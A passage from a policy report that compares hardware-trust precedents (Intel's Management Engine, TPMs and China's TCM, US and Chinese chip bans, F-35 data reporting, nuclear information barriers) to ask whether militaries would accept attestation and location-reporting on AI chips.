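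The setting turns off most of the engine, but the engine's start-up code still runs every time, and an attacker could exploit a flaw in it. For this reason, Pearson (2017), writing on a mailing list for firmware developers, objected to calling the engine "disabled". Boot Guard, an Intel function that checks a computer's start-up firmware, also remains active, although the setting changes one of its options in a way the researchers could not explain. A customer who used the setting would lose remote management but could keep the firmware check.

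Intel confirmed the link to the NSA programme, telling the researchers that equipment manufacturers had asked for the change to support a customer's evaluation of the High Assurance Platform. It said it had done only limited testing and did not officially support the change. The Register received the same statement for its article *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017). The setting lets the computer's owner turn off a function the supplier built in, which is the reverse of the kill switch that worries foreign buyers of AI chips.

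The episode shows that a customer connected to a US government programme wanted most of the engine off, and that Intel was willing to provide a way. It is not evidence of a backdoor. A message that Shuster (2017) quotes from the same mailing list took the setting as a virtual admission by the NSA that nobody can trust the engine, but Intel's account does not support this. Security officers often remove a function simply because nobody needs it and it might contain a flaw, without suspecting the manufacturer. Ermolov and Goryachy thought that government agencies wanted to reduce the risk of leaks. Intel's statement does not give the number of government computers that used the setting.

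Owners who tried to remove the engine themselves risked having their computer shut down after half an hour, while Intel's own setting worked reliably in the researchers' tests. Nvidia could similarly offer classified sites a signed version of its firmware with location checks turned off, which the Chip Security Act does not require even for chips in the United States. An attestation could record that the checks were off, so a site could not use this version secretly. A foreign ministry would have difficulty persuading Nvidia to provide it. Intel made its change for equipment manufacturers with a US government programme in mind, and a small foreign buyer would have much less influence.

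### The Trusted Platform Module in Pentagon computers

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, or part of a larger chip, that stores keys and records what software a computer loads as it starts. In March 2014 the Defense Department instructed its components to buy computers that contain one. NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) explains which uses are compulsory. The department's technical rules require TPMs to protect login credentials on centrally managed computers. The rules also require many devices to protect stored data, which is usually, though not always, done with a TPM. The TPM can withhold the key to an encrypted disk unless the computer's firmware and start-up settings match their recorded state.

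The record works through a chain of hashes. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different number. Before the computer runs a new component, it calculates the component's hash and passes it to the TPM, which updates a register:

new register value = hash(old register value + component's hash)

Here the plus sign means joining the two numbers end to end. The final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. Malicious software that starts late can only add to the chain, so it cannot erase the evidence that it loaded. In an attestation, the TPM signs the register values.

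The Pentagon has more control over the signing key in its TPMs than owners of Nvidia chips have over theirs. Every TPM comes from the factory with an endorsement key, which the NSA compares to a serial number when it is used for identification, but this key cannot sign attestations. The department's administrators create a separate identity key for that in the TPM when they put the computer into service. The department then knows which key belongs to which computer and can check the signatures on its own servers. Attestation on an Nvidia chip depends on a key that Nvidia built in, and normally also on Nvidia's online service.

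The department still has to trust the TPM's manufacturer to some extent. If the manufacturer had weakened the chip's random number generator, as the NSA apparently did with Dual_EC, it might be able to predict the identity key. The NSA lists Nuvoton (Taiwanese), STMicroelectronics (French-Italian, based in Switzerland) and Infineon (German) as common makers of separate TPMs, and AMD and Intel as makers of built-in ones. The Pentagon therefore allows foreign companies to supply its roots of trust, at least those from friendly places.

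In 2023 the NSA issued guidance on buying computers for national security systems, a legal category that includes all classified systems. The agency advises buyers to specify a TPM and use it with a platform certificate, a signed factory record of a computer's parts. Staff can compare the record with the computer that arrives and may find that someone has replaced a component. The check would probably miss a separate tracker like those that US agents hid in server shipments, because such a device need not connect to the computer.

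The Pentagon has been more cautious about acting on the results. A TPM only records and signs, so another program has to read the record and decide, for example, whether to let the computer join a network. The NSA recommends several further uses of TPMs but has not made them compulsory, because it believes some could reduce the availability of computers unacceptably for some missions. It expects to require more of them as the technology matures. The caution is understandable, since an ordinary firmware update changes the register values as an attack does, and an automatic system that confused the two could lock out a working computer during an operation.

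To tell an update from an attack, the owner needs reference values for legitimate software, but the NSA says few suppliers publish them. The agency has written its own open-source program, Host Integrity at Runtime and Startup, which gathers TPM evidence and reports changes to the owner. As of November 2024, the program could not automatically import suppliers' reference values or decide which computers to admit. Even with its own keys and software, the Pentagon therefore still depends on suppliers for reference values.

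### China's Trusted Cryptography Module

China decided early not to depend on the TPM. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports that China set up a trusted computing group in 2006 because of security concerns, and also to produce technology with Chinese intellectual property. In December 2007 China issued the first specification for its own module, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM).

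The TCM does much the same work as a TPM but uses Chinese algorithms. ICMC's *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015), a presentation at an international cryptography conference, lists the main ones. SM2 is a public-key method that can produce signatures, SM3 calculates hashes and SM4 encrypts data. China has kept its trusted computing standards up to date. The National Cryptography Administration's *Trusted computing* (2020) replaced the 2012 specification of the module's interface, and *GM/T 0011-2023*, a later standard, refers to both the TCM and SM2.

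Beijing also restricted foreign modules. According to a database compiled by ECIPE, a trade-policy think tank in Brussels, the Chinese encryption regulator began in 2007 to treat TPMs as core encryption products, which foreign companies could no longer make or sell in China. Every encryption product needed the regulator's certification, and in practice the regulator reportedly certified only Chinese-owned companies. The 2015 presentation describes the same rule and lists TPM chips among the products it covered, although software and firmware were exempt.

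By excluding foreign manufacturers, Beijing avoided having to trust them and gave Chinese companies a protected market. The public record does not show which of these aims mattered more. The algorithms alone do not explain the restriction, because China has published SM2, SM3 and SM4, and a foreign manufacturer could build them into a chip. The international TPM standard has supported all three since its second version. The signing key was not the obvious problem either, since a Chinese owner of a foreign TPM could have created an identity key, as the Pentagon does.

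The restrictions on ordinary buyers have since loosened. According to Inside Privacy's *China Issued the Commercial Encryption Product Certification Catalogue and Certification*, China's Encryption Law ended the compulsory approval of commercial encryption products, and regulators set out a voluntary certification scheme in May 2020. In *TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)*, a server manual page, Lenovo says that the server's integrated TPM is not supported in mainland China but that customers there can install an adapter with either a TCM or a TPM.

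A dispute over office equipment shows the same trend. Around 2023 Chinese officials were drafting a security standard for printers, scanners and copiers. Early versions would have made the TCM compulsory and shut foreign suppliers out of government purchases. They also required that political or diplomatic factors not interrupt the supply of third-party technology, which no American company could have guaranteed. Foreign suppliers objected that replacing TPMs with TCMs would cost too much. China dropped the other provisions and made the TCM optional in the final standard of September 2024.

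This flexibility does not extend to secret facilities. Chinese law puts encryption that protects state secrets in separate categories with much stricter rules, and the 2015 presentation describes the commercial scheme as covering products that involve no state secrets. A printer in a municipal office may therefore use a foreign module, but an outsider can infer very little from that about what a military command would accept.

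An American verifier could easily check a TCM's signature, because anyone can implement SM2, but would still have to rely on a rival's root of trust. The Chinese state could have had the manufacturer keep copies of the private keys, and could then sign whatever it wanted the verifier to read.

### Bans on each other's chips

Both governments also restrict equipment based on who made it, regardless of its function. The US defence act for fiscal 2019 barred federal agencies from buying telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from five Chinese companies, including Huawei and ZTE. The fiscal 2023 act added a ban, starting in December 2027, on electronics containing chips from the Chinese manufacturers SMIC, YMTC and CXMT. Neither law exempts equipment whose keys the American buyer controls.

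American lawmakers sometimes define the threat strictly by a company's location. Krishnamoorthi's (2025) *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* would have required the Pentagon to assess the dangers of microelectronics from rival states. It covers any chip from a company with its headquarters, main business or legal registration in a listed country, such as China or Russia. It covers modules that connect devices to a network only if the Defense Secretary also finds, from technical and other evidence, that they pose a significant threat.

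The House added several more restrictions to its defence bill for fiscal 2027. According to House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, members approved these amendments by voice vote:

- Contractors that are critical to military operations would have 72 hours to report any hardware, software or firmware in covered networks that Chinese companies made or are linked to.
- The Pentagon could not buy certain Chinese semiconductors made on silicon carbide wafers.
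- Rail cars that the department owns or leases could not carry sensitive monitoring technology from prohibited foreign manufacturers.
- The department could not award certain telecommunications contracts to a company that foreign law might compel to disclose the department's information.

The rail-car amendment is the most relevant to tracked AI chips. Monitoring equipment on a rail car can show where military cargo is going, and the House does not want a rival's companies to supply that equipment. The silicon carbide ban probably has a different purpose. Silicon carbide chips mostly control electric power and handle no secret data, so the more likely worry is that China could cut off the supply.

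China's rules for sensitive systems are older. ECIPE describes a scheme, reported in 2007, that grades computer systems from one to five by sensitivity. Systems at grade three and above had to use products from Chinese security companies, with Chinese intellectual property in the key components. Manufacturers, including Chinese ones, also had to disclose their source code and encryption keys, which suggests that officials did not consider domestic origin sufficient for these systems.

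The policy later extended to the main processors in ordinary government computers. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that Chinese ministries had told government bodies above the township level to buy "safe and reliable" processors and operating systems. A state testing centre had approved 18 processors, all from Chinese companies and none from Intel or AMD.

Approved processors could contain foreign technology. Some of the 18 used x86, the instruction set that Intel created. Hygon, a Chinese company, based its x86 server processors on a design that AMD licensed to Chinese joint ventures in 2016. Hygon added support for China's own encryption algorithms. A processor based on American technology seems acceptable if a Chinese company controls the finished product and its security functions.

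In October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry body close to the CAC, called for a security review of Intel's products. It complained of frequent flaws and high failure rates, and it also cited the setting that Positive Technologies had found for turning off the Management Engine. The association argued that if the NSA could turn off the engine in its own computers while it kept running in everyone else's, only the NSA would be protected. Intel replied that it took product safety seriously and would discuss the matter with the authorities.

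The association was right that the setting existed and that Intel had not told ordinary customers about it. Chinese officials could reasonably resent that American buyers had obtained a safer configuration. But the association had no evidence that the NSA had ever used the engine to enter a computer. The setting had been public for seven years, so Chinese engineers could have used it themselves, though without support from Intel. The accusation came during the wider dispute over chips and, like the later charge against Nvidia's H20, served China's own chipmakers.

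### The secure AI data centre amendment

In June 2026 Congress began to consider a form of attestation for the Pentagon's own AI systems. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Houchin, 2026) proposed that the Defense Department build and test prototypes of highly secure AI data centres, in consultation with the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI standards centre. The data centres would be designed to withstand attacks by other states and stop them from stealing or sabotaging AI models. The Defense Department would also assess whether current security frameworks can protect AI systems that do classified work.

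The most relevant part covers inference-only machines, which run finished AI models but do not train new ones. The department would prototype machines that prevent anyone from copying or altering a model without permission and that include ways to "securely or cryptographically verify that only authorized workloads are executed". The word "or" allows methods without cryptographic proof, and the amendment does not specify a design. A protected controller could, for example, hash each program and model before it runs, compare the hash with an approved list and sign a record of the result.

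The House adopted the amendment by voice vote as part of a large group of amendments. The House Rules Committee lists Houchin's text as amendment 161, and the Cloakroom's record shows the vote on that amendment. The statement from Speaker Johnson's office, *House passes FY27 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), is dated 22 July, and E&E News' *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language* gives the final vote on the bill as 216 to 212. Neither the programme nor the Chip Security Act had become law by early December.

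The vote is weak evidence that Congress has thought about workload verification. The amendment had sponsors from both parties, but the summary that members saw described it only as an assessment of existing security frameworks and tools, and did not mention prototypes or cryptographic proof. If the programme survives and the president signs the bill on 20 December 2026, the Pentagon would have to brief Congress by mid-June 2027 and report its results by December 2027.

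The programme could help an AI agreement even though the amendment does not mention one. A government that had promised not to train certain models would similarly need to prove that its chips had run only permitted work. The Pentagon's money and test sites might help engineers extend attestation from a chip's firmware to the AI software it runs. But under the amendment the Pentagon would presumably decide which workloads are authorised and would check the proof itself. A rival would also want to know what the approved programs do, which a list of hashes does not reveal.

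### Nvidia's attestation in classified clouds

Nvidia's attestation may already be in use on classified systems, but the public evidence is indirect. In April 2025 Google announced that customers would be able to run its Gemini models on their own premises with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it. Google also said the US government had authorised the air-gapped version of the same cloud product for secret and top secret work. A customer who uses confidential computing properly should check the chips' attestations first, because otherwise the customer has no proof that the protection is on.

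The announcement does not show that any intelligence or defence agency has turned the mode on or checks the results. Operators of a classified site might decide that guards, shielding and an air gap protect the data well enough. But Nvidia's Trust Outpost, which stores reference data for attestation on the customer's premises, suggests that the company expects demand from air-gapped sites. Even if agencies are using attestation, they would be checking their own chips.

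### Whether keys or origin decide

The table sets the main cases side by side.

| Equipment | Manufacturer | Who controls the keys | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management Engine, for the US high-assurance programme | American | Intel signs the firmware | Customers obtained a way to turn most of it off |
| TPM in Pentagon computers | American, Taiwanese or European | The Pentagon creates the identity key | Requires it |
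| Foreign TPM in China from 2007 | Foreign | The owner can create the identity key | Barred foreign makers, then loosened the rules for commercial use |
| TCM in China | Chinese | The owner, under Chinese standards | Developed and promoted it |
| Chips from SMIC, YMTC and CXMT in US federal systems | Chinese | Varies | Banned from December 2027 |
| Intel and AMD processors in Chinese government offices | American | Intel and AMD sign the firmware | Left them off the approved list |

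Control of the keys does not seem to be enough to make a security processor acceptable to either government. Beijing barred foreign TPMs, and the American bans do not exempt Chinese chips whose keys the buyer created. Domestic origin is not enough either, since an American programme needed a way to turn off an American company's Management Engine, and China's rules for sensitive systems demanded source code and keys from Chinese suppliers. The Pentagon does not always require domestic origin, because it can buy TPMs from foreign companies such as Infineon and Nuvoton.

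The cases fit a combination of the two better. Each government first excludes manufacturers that a rival could put under pressure, then prefers, among the rest, equipment it can control. Origin here depends less on where the chip was designed than on which government can give orders to the company that signs the firmware. That would explain why a processor derived from AMD's design can be acceptable in Beijing when AMD's own product is not. The House amendment on telecommunications contracts states the concern almost directly, because its test is whether foreign law could force a company to disclose the Pentagon's information.

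This explanation has weaknesses. Both governments also want to support their own chip industries, and a ban meant to protect domestic companies looks the same as one meant to protect secrets. The rules on printers and power chips probably owe more to cost and supply than to fear of surveillance. The two factors also haven't been cleanly tested, since neither government appears to have seriously considered using a rival's chip for secret work on condition that it could replace every key and all the firmware.

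These cases also don't include a chip that reports to a rival. A Chinese ministry that trusts a Chinese chip because only Beijing controls it might well refuse the same chip if it also had to report to Washington. With TPMs, the Pentagon has approved suppliers, its own identity keys and its own checking software, but it still has not made every use of attestation compulsory, partly because a failed check could disable a computer. This caution about shutting out its own computers suggests that a military is very unlikely to let another government stop its AI chips.

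## The F-35's reporting system and its foreign owners

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter that sends data about its condition and use to the United States, even when another country owns it. Allied air forces from Norway to Japan fly it. In the 2010s, some of them threatened to leave the programme over this reporting, according to Pentagon documents. They eventually got a filter that lets them withhold data, but they still depend on the United States to keep the aircraft useful.

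### What each aircraft reports

The data travel through the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), developed by the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, describes their path. The pilot carries the mission plan to the jet on a portable memory device called the "brick", which also stores mission and maintenance data during the flight. After landing, ground crew load the data onto the squadron's server. This server is linked to a national server, which most countries have, and through it to a single central unit that Lockheed owns. All F-35 data pass through the central unit.

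Lockheed and the Pentagon's F-35 Joint Program Office use the maintenance data to see which parts are wearing out and which faults are common. The brick can also hold far more sensitive material. *Foreign F-35 Users Spend Millions To Stop Jet's Computer From Sharing*, an article on the military news site TWZ, lists flight paths, video, communications data and the positions of radars the jet has detected. It is unclear how much of this ALIS sent to the United States. The foreign owners were not sure either, which was partly why they were worried.

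Even plain maintenance records reveal operations. Suppose a part's record shows 600 flight hours left before replacement, and a week later it shows 580. The jet has flown 20 hours in that week, which is a lot for a fighter in peacetime. Someone with the records of a whole squadron could see that the squadron was preparing for something.

ALIS also reports whether a jet is fit to fly, and it has often been wrong. Many parts have an electronic record, and if a record is missing or corrupt, ALIS signals that the aircraft should stay on the ground. Of 263 spare parts that one US site received in June 2018, 213 came without their records. Another site lost 9% of its possible flight hours in a year, mainly because of such errors. But ALIS does not lock the aircraft, so squadron leaders can overrule the warning, and at one site they commonly let jets fly with more than 20 faulty records. If ALIS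 had been able to stop the engines, bad data would have grounded many more sound aircraft.

The Pentagon has been replacing ALIS since 2020 with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), which has lighter hardware and should be faster and more secure. The transition is slow, and DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, a review by the Pentagon's testing office, shows ALIS still in use in fiscal 2025. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software* (2026) describes a further $47.6 million order for transition work due to finish in December 2026. Government programmers will write ODIN's software, which should give the Pentagon more control over the system and Lockheed less. Foreign owners will see less change because ODIN keeps the same structure of unit, country and enterprise levels, as DOT&E noted in an earlier assessment.

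### What the owner needs in return

An F-35 needs constant support, and American companies or agencies control most of it.

| What the owner needs | Where it comes from | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Spare parts | A pool that all owners share | Jets stop flying as parts wear out |
| Repair of sealed electronics | Approved facilities in the United States and a few other countries | Faulty units stay faulty, because the owner's staff do not know how to repair them |
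| Software updates | Lockheed, through ALIS | Flaws remain and new functions do not arrive |
| Mission data | Mostly laboratories in the United States | The jet is worse at recognising threats and avoiding radar |

Mission data files model enemy radars and other threats. The jet uses them to identify what it detects and to choose a route on which it is hard to detect. The files go out of date as enemies change their equipment. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* (2025) reports that a US Air Force unit programmes them for most foreign owners, who pay for the work, and that US policy bars those countries from running independent tests outside the continental United States. It also cites the aviation writer Bill Sweetman, who says that Britain asked for its own reprogramming laboratory and that Washington definitively refused in 2009, judging that the partners were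 already committed.

Britain later got part of what it wanted when it and Australia paid $150.6 million to be able to build and modify their own mission data, according to AFCEA's *Lockheed to Build F-35 Mission Data Files for Australia and United Kingdom*. Canada shares the resulting laboratory. Jennings's *Lockheed Martin to upgrade F-35 mission data lab* describes it as a way for the three countries to reprogramme the jets quickly for their own missions.

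The shared parts pool is a weakness even when everyone acts in good faith. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time US F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal 2021 to 44% in fiscal 2025, partly because of a shortage of spare parts. If the US government quietly slowed deliveries to one country, that country might at first mistake the delay for the ordinary shortage.

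### The partners' objections and the filter

Australia's defence ministry reviewed the security of ALIS data in 2013, and the partners then spent years asking for a way to control which data left their countries. The Pentagon did not list the problem as a serious deficiency until December 2016. *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't* (Defense News, 2019) quotes internal documents that describe the US armed services as "ambivalent" about it, probably because their own data stayed in the country.

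According to the same documents, at least two countries, which are not named, had threatened either to leave the programme or to stop sending data. Vice Admiral Mat Winter, who ran the programme, said that no partner had ever made such a threat to him. The documents are fairly good evidence that officials took the threat seriously, but not that any government was close to leaving.

In October 2016 the Pentagon planned a study of a "sovereign data gateway", a filter that each country would install on its national server. The Register (2016) reported that the gateway could block, change or delay sensitive data, and questioned whether partners would be able to see its source code. Without waiting for the gateway, some partners wrote temporary software patches, Norway and Italy set up a joint laboratory at an air base in Florida, and Australia planned its own interim filter.

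Lockheed won the $26.1 million contract for the permanent filter in August 2018. FlightGlobal's *Lockheed to build ALIS data transfer controls* reports that foreign partners contributed $5.5 million and the US services paid the rest. TWZ wrote at the time that the partners had paid for everything, but FlightGlobal's figures for each contributor are more specific. Defense Daily's *Contract Award Lockheed Martin Corp* records another $22.1 million for work to protect each country's data within ALIS.

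By June 2019 Norway, Israel, Britain and Italy had the filter, which let them review outgoing messages and block details such as pilots' names and the location and availability of aircraft. A later version was meant to separate, within each message, the data a country would release from the data it would not. Lockheed uses the data to predict maintenance, so an owner that blocks too much may have to carry out extra inspections and wait longer for parts.

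The partners were also relying on Lockheed to build the tool that limits what Lockheed receives. Crypto AG's customers made a similar mistake when they let the company's own engineers check its machines. An F-35 owner could reduce the risk by recording everything that leaves its national server and comparing it with what the filter is supposed to allow, though encryption would make that harder.

### Israel's exception

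According to TWZ, Israel is the only owner to have negotiated a deal that lets it operate its jets outside ALIS and ODIN, install its own software and carry out the deepest level of maintenance independently. It also has a special test aircraft for its version, the F-35I.

Israel has not cut itself off, however. It still needs spare parts from abroad, and it is on the US Air Force's list of countries that pay for American mission data support. Winter also named it among the first users of the filter, and a country that sent nothing would have little use for one. Israel therefore seems to have secured the right to disconnect while still using the shared system when it chooses. So the United States can supply an advanced weapon without requiring a permanent connection. Other owners have not obtained the same terms, which suggests that bargaining power mattered more than any technical obstacle.

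### The kill switch alarm of 2025

In March 2025 the Trump administration abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. European newspapers then asked whether Washington could disable allied F-35s remotely. Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours* traces the idea to an unsubstantiated rumour on social media.

General Frederik Vansina, Belgium's chief of defence, said on 5 March that his country had "no indication that this is possible". Two days later the Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block the jets from outside, for example by interfering with their electronics, and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use its weapons in its own defence. The Joint Program Office said on 18 March that "there is no kill switch".

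Nobody has published evidence to the contrary. Vansina's cautious statement is probably the most a customer can honestly say, since a buyer cannot rule out a hidden function in a jet any more than in a chip. The programme office is better placed to know, but it also has an interest in reassuring buyers.

TWZ argued that the question hardly mattered, because the United States could achieve nearly the same result by ending its support. A fleet without that support could fly for a while on stored parts and parts taken from other jets, but with badly reduced capabilities. The Swiss ministry conceded part of this point, saying that Switzerland could be completely independent only if it developed its weapons and all their components itself, which it considered unrealistic.

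The dependence is arguably less alarming than it sounds. Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defence think tank, pointed out that a country relying on the United States for satellites, targeting and munitions would have bigger problems than its F-35 software. Cutting off an ally would also break contracts and could damage the rest of the programme, which relies on foreign suppliers. Greg Bagwell, a former Royal Air Force officer, noted that the British company BAE Systems earned 42% of its revenue in the United States in 2023. Because of these ties, a cut-off would harm both sides, but it remains possible.

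The United States, with the support of other partners, expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019, mainly because Turkey had bought Russian S-400 air defence missiles. Turkey did not receive jets it had already paid for, and its companies lost their place in the supply chain. Washington needed no special function in the aircraft to do this. Because the jets had not been delivered, the case does not show how quickly a fleet already in service would decline if its owner were expelled.

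Hostile hackers are a separate danger, which the programme office's denial did not address. An enemy that broke into ALIS might feed it false data or disable part of it in a crisis. DOT&E reports that testers found new flaws in fiscal 2025 even though they completed only three of nine planned cybersecurity tests, partly because the team had lost staff.

### Purchase decisions through 2026

Canada has reconsidered its purchase most seriously. It agreed in early 2023 to buy 88 F-35s for C$19 billion (US$13.9 billion). In March 2025 Prime Minister Mark Carney ordered a review because Canada relied too heavily on the American defence industry, according to CP24's *Canada is still reviewing plan to buy US fighter jets* (2026). Portugal's defence minister had expressed doubts the same month. Neither politician mentioned a kill switch, according to Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill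 Switch*.

The Canadian review missed its deadline by more than a year. Defence Industry Europe's *Canada weighs buying about 60 Saab Gripen fighters* (2026) describes an option to take only about 30 F-35s and buy some 60 Gripens from the Swedish company Saab, with an announcement expected after the US elections in November. Pugliese's *If Canada picks the Gripen fighter, these local firms would help Saab* (2026) reports that Saab has offered to build the jets in Canada with local companies. Canada's first two F-35s arrived in late October 2026, and Defence Minister David McGuinty said on 29 October that the purchase was still under review, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase after RCAF received its first jets* (2026).

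Canada's fear of dependence is hard to separate from its other motives. President Trump had threatened Canada with tariffs and called for it to become the 51st US state, and the Gripen offer would bring manufacturing jobs. The Gripen also would not end Canada's reliance on the United States, because its engine is an American design.

Demand has held up elsewhere. In June 2026, Germany's options included ordering more F-35s after its joint European fighter project collapsed (Sprenger, 2026, *After FCAS demise, Germany's options include ordering more F-35 warplanes*). In July, Trump suggested he might lift the ban on sales to Turkey (McIntyre, 2026, *Can Turkey finally be trusted with America's premier fighter jet?*). In September, the State Department approved a possible sale of 48 jets to Saudi Arabia for an estimated $24.3 billion (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Approves F-35 Foreign Military Sale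 to Saudi Arabia*). The alarm has put one large order in doubt, but many governments still seem to think the dependence is worth accepting.

### What carries over to AI chips

An allied defence ministry with 10,000 American AI chips could copy the partners' filter. The chips would send their signed messages to a gateway controlled by the ministry, and ministry staff would inspect each message before releasing it. Unlike the gateway planned for ALIS, this one could not change a message without invalidating its signature, so the verifier could trust any message that arrived with a valid signature.

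But filtering works better for maintenance than for verification. When Norway removes a jet's location from a message, Lockheed can still use the engine data, and Norway bears most of any loss of service. If a ministry removes a chip's location from an export-control report, the verifier has nothing left to check and may suspect diversion. The two sides would need to agree in advance on what the ministry could withhold. Timed location checks would not work through the gateway, because inspection would delay the replies.

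The F-35's owners also get maintenance advice and parts in return for their data, whereas a ministry gets no such benefit from a location ping. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is closer to ALIS in this respect, because it helps operators monitor the health of their chips. Allies may accept reporting more readily as part of a useful service, though they would lose that service if they refused to report.

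Losing supplier support would probably hurt a data centre more slowly than an air force. Chips in an air-gapped building can keep computing without new threat data or frequent spare parts. The ministry would go without security fixes, replacements for failed chips and access to newer models, so the pressure would build over years. The limits on kill switches in the US Chip Security Act would not prevent this, because a supplier can withhold an update or a sale without adding anything to the chip. Chips with renewable licences could leave a ministry more exposed than any F-35 owner, because the supplier could refuse to renew them.

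The partners helped pay for the programme, their companies make parts for it, and changes to its cost-sharing rules require the consent of every affected participant. A ministry that buys chips from Nvidia has none of these advantages, only a contract. Even with them, the partners waited about six years from Australia's review to the first working filters. AI chips may be obsolete in less time than that, so a ministry should settle the terms before it buys.

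Allies have also accepted the F-35's conditions because they had few alternatives. Bronk estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35. Allied buyers of advanced AI chips are in a somewhat similar position because the leading designs are American, whereas China can turn to Huawei. When the European Union sought to rely less on American companies for sensitive digital systems, its defence sector warned of the risks, according to IO+'s *EU wants to exclude U.S. tech. Defense warns of risks* (2026).

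The F-35's foreign owners are allies of the United States, so the jet is not an example of a rival accepting such a system. The United States knows how many jets each ally has because it approved the sales, but a rival may keep the size and even the existence of a military data centre secret. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey, a NATO member, from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian weapon that might have exposed the jet's secrets. Rivals negotiating over AI chips would begin with far less trust than the United States and Turkey had then.

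## Monitoring equipment inside nuclear weapons facilities

The United States and Russia have faced similar distrust in nuclear arms control. Since the early 1990s, engineers in several countries have tried to build a device that could confirm a sealed container holds nuclear weapon material without revealing the weapon's design. These devices are the closest precedent for a rival's electronics operating beside military secrets. Several of the devices worked in trials, but no government has used one to check a warhead under a treaty.

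### Certification and authentication

Suppose American inspectors bring a radiation detector to a Russian weapons plant. Russian security officers have to certify it, so they take it apart to look for a hidden memory or transmitter. The Americans have to authenticate it, because while the Russians had the device to themselves, they could have added a switch that makes it approve whatever they put in front of it. If the Americans then take it away to look for such a switch, they could add a transmitter, and the Russians would have to certify it again.

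MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, consider either authentication or certification relatively straightforward by itself. Doing both is harder because the host and the inspectors each want to be the last to inspect the device in private. Buying an ordinary commercial detector does not solve this for long. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, treats equipment as supplied by whichever side last had sole control of it, so a standard product that the host bought and stored before the inspection counts as the host's own. The inspectors also cannot expect to take the device home afterwards, because by then it has handled secret data.

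The host's concerns seem to take priority over the inspectors'. The host demands complete confidence that nothing will leak, while the inspectors settle for what the field calls "appropriate" confidence in the readings. MacArthur and colleagues think two things restore the balance. Either side can veto the design, and under most treaties the two sides take turns as host, so a government that takes advantage can expect the same treatment when the roles reverse. An AI agreement between rivals could work this way, but an export rule such as the US Chip Security Act could not, because the United States would accept no checks in return.

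The host and the inspectors both prefer a simple device with complete documentation, no unnecessary functions and no component that only one side understands. The host also insists that the device contain no secrets when it is off, and the inspectors care most about seals that would reveal tampering.

### How an information barrier works

Weapons-grade plutonium is mostly plutonium-239, with a smaller share of a heavier form, plutonium-240. The exact proportions in a warhead may be secret, but two governments can openly agree that a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1 counts as weapons-grade. An information barrier can then check a warhead as follows:

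1. The host's staff place the warhead, in a sealed container, next to a detector that records the energies of the gamma rays it emits.
2. Each form of plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a processor inside a shielded enclosure can calculate the ratio. Suppose it is 0.06.
3. The processor compares 0.06 with the agreed limit of 0.1.
4. A green light comes on outside the enclosure. If the ratio had been too high, the light would have been red.
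5. The processor deletes the measurements.

The inspectors learn that the ratio is below 0.1, but not that it is 0.06. Engineers layer shielding, software and procedures so that no single failure reveals the exact ratio.

The information barrier also hides most of what inspectors would normally use to judge whether an instrument is working. An expert can check a full gamma-ray spectrum for signs of tampering, but a green light is easy to fake with a battery and a bulb, so inspectors need some other reason to trust it.

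### The Trilateral Initiative and the device in Sarov

The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, was a joint effort by the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. The two countries planned to place plutonium and uranium from their weapons under permanent IAEA monitoring, even while the material's shape and composition were still secret. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, recounts in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the participants first looked for an instrument that could take unrestricted measurements but could not extract secrets. They found none, so they chose information barriers.

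They also limited the equipment to confirming that a container held weapons-quality plutonium. Confirming that the contents were a warhead or part of one would have raised far greater security concerns.

By November 2001 Russia and the United States had nearly completed a model agreement with the IAEA and essentially settled the arrangements for one storage site in each country. The new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested, and in 2002 the participants declared the Trilateral Initiative a success and closed it. Each country was then supposed to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA, but neither did, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), an account of a seminar in Vienna.

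The project's final report found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the work. That seems too optimistic, because Shea himself listed instrument authentication among the unresolved issues at the Vienna seminar.

Engineers continued to work on the device, which they called AVNG, short for attribute verification with neutrons and gamma rays. According to *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019), all three parties contributed to the initial design. The United States paid for the final version, and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons institute in the city of Sarov, built it. The device was essentially a small shielded room. It tested whether a container held plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, and whether there was more than 2 kg of plutonium.

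AVNG had a secure mode, which showed only lights, and an open mode, which displayed the full measurements of unclassified test material. The Americans needed to know that it measured in the same way in both. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) describes the safeguard, which used two computers. One took the measurements, and the other controlled the system and detected which type of container was inside. Information could pass only from the measuring computer to the controlling one, so the measuring computer had no signal that would let it behave differently in secure mode. A dishonest host might still have programmed the measuring computer to recognise the test material by its radiation.

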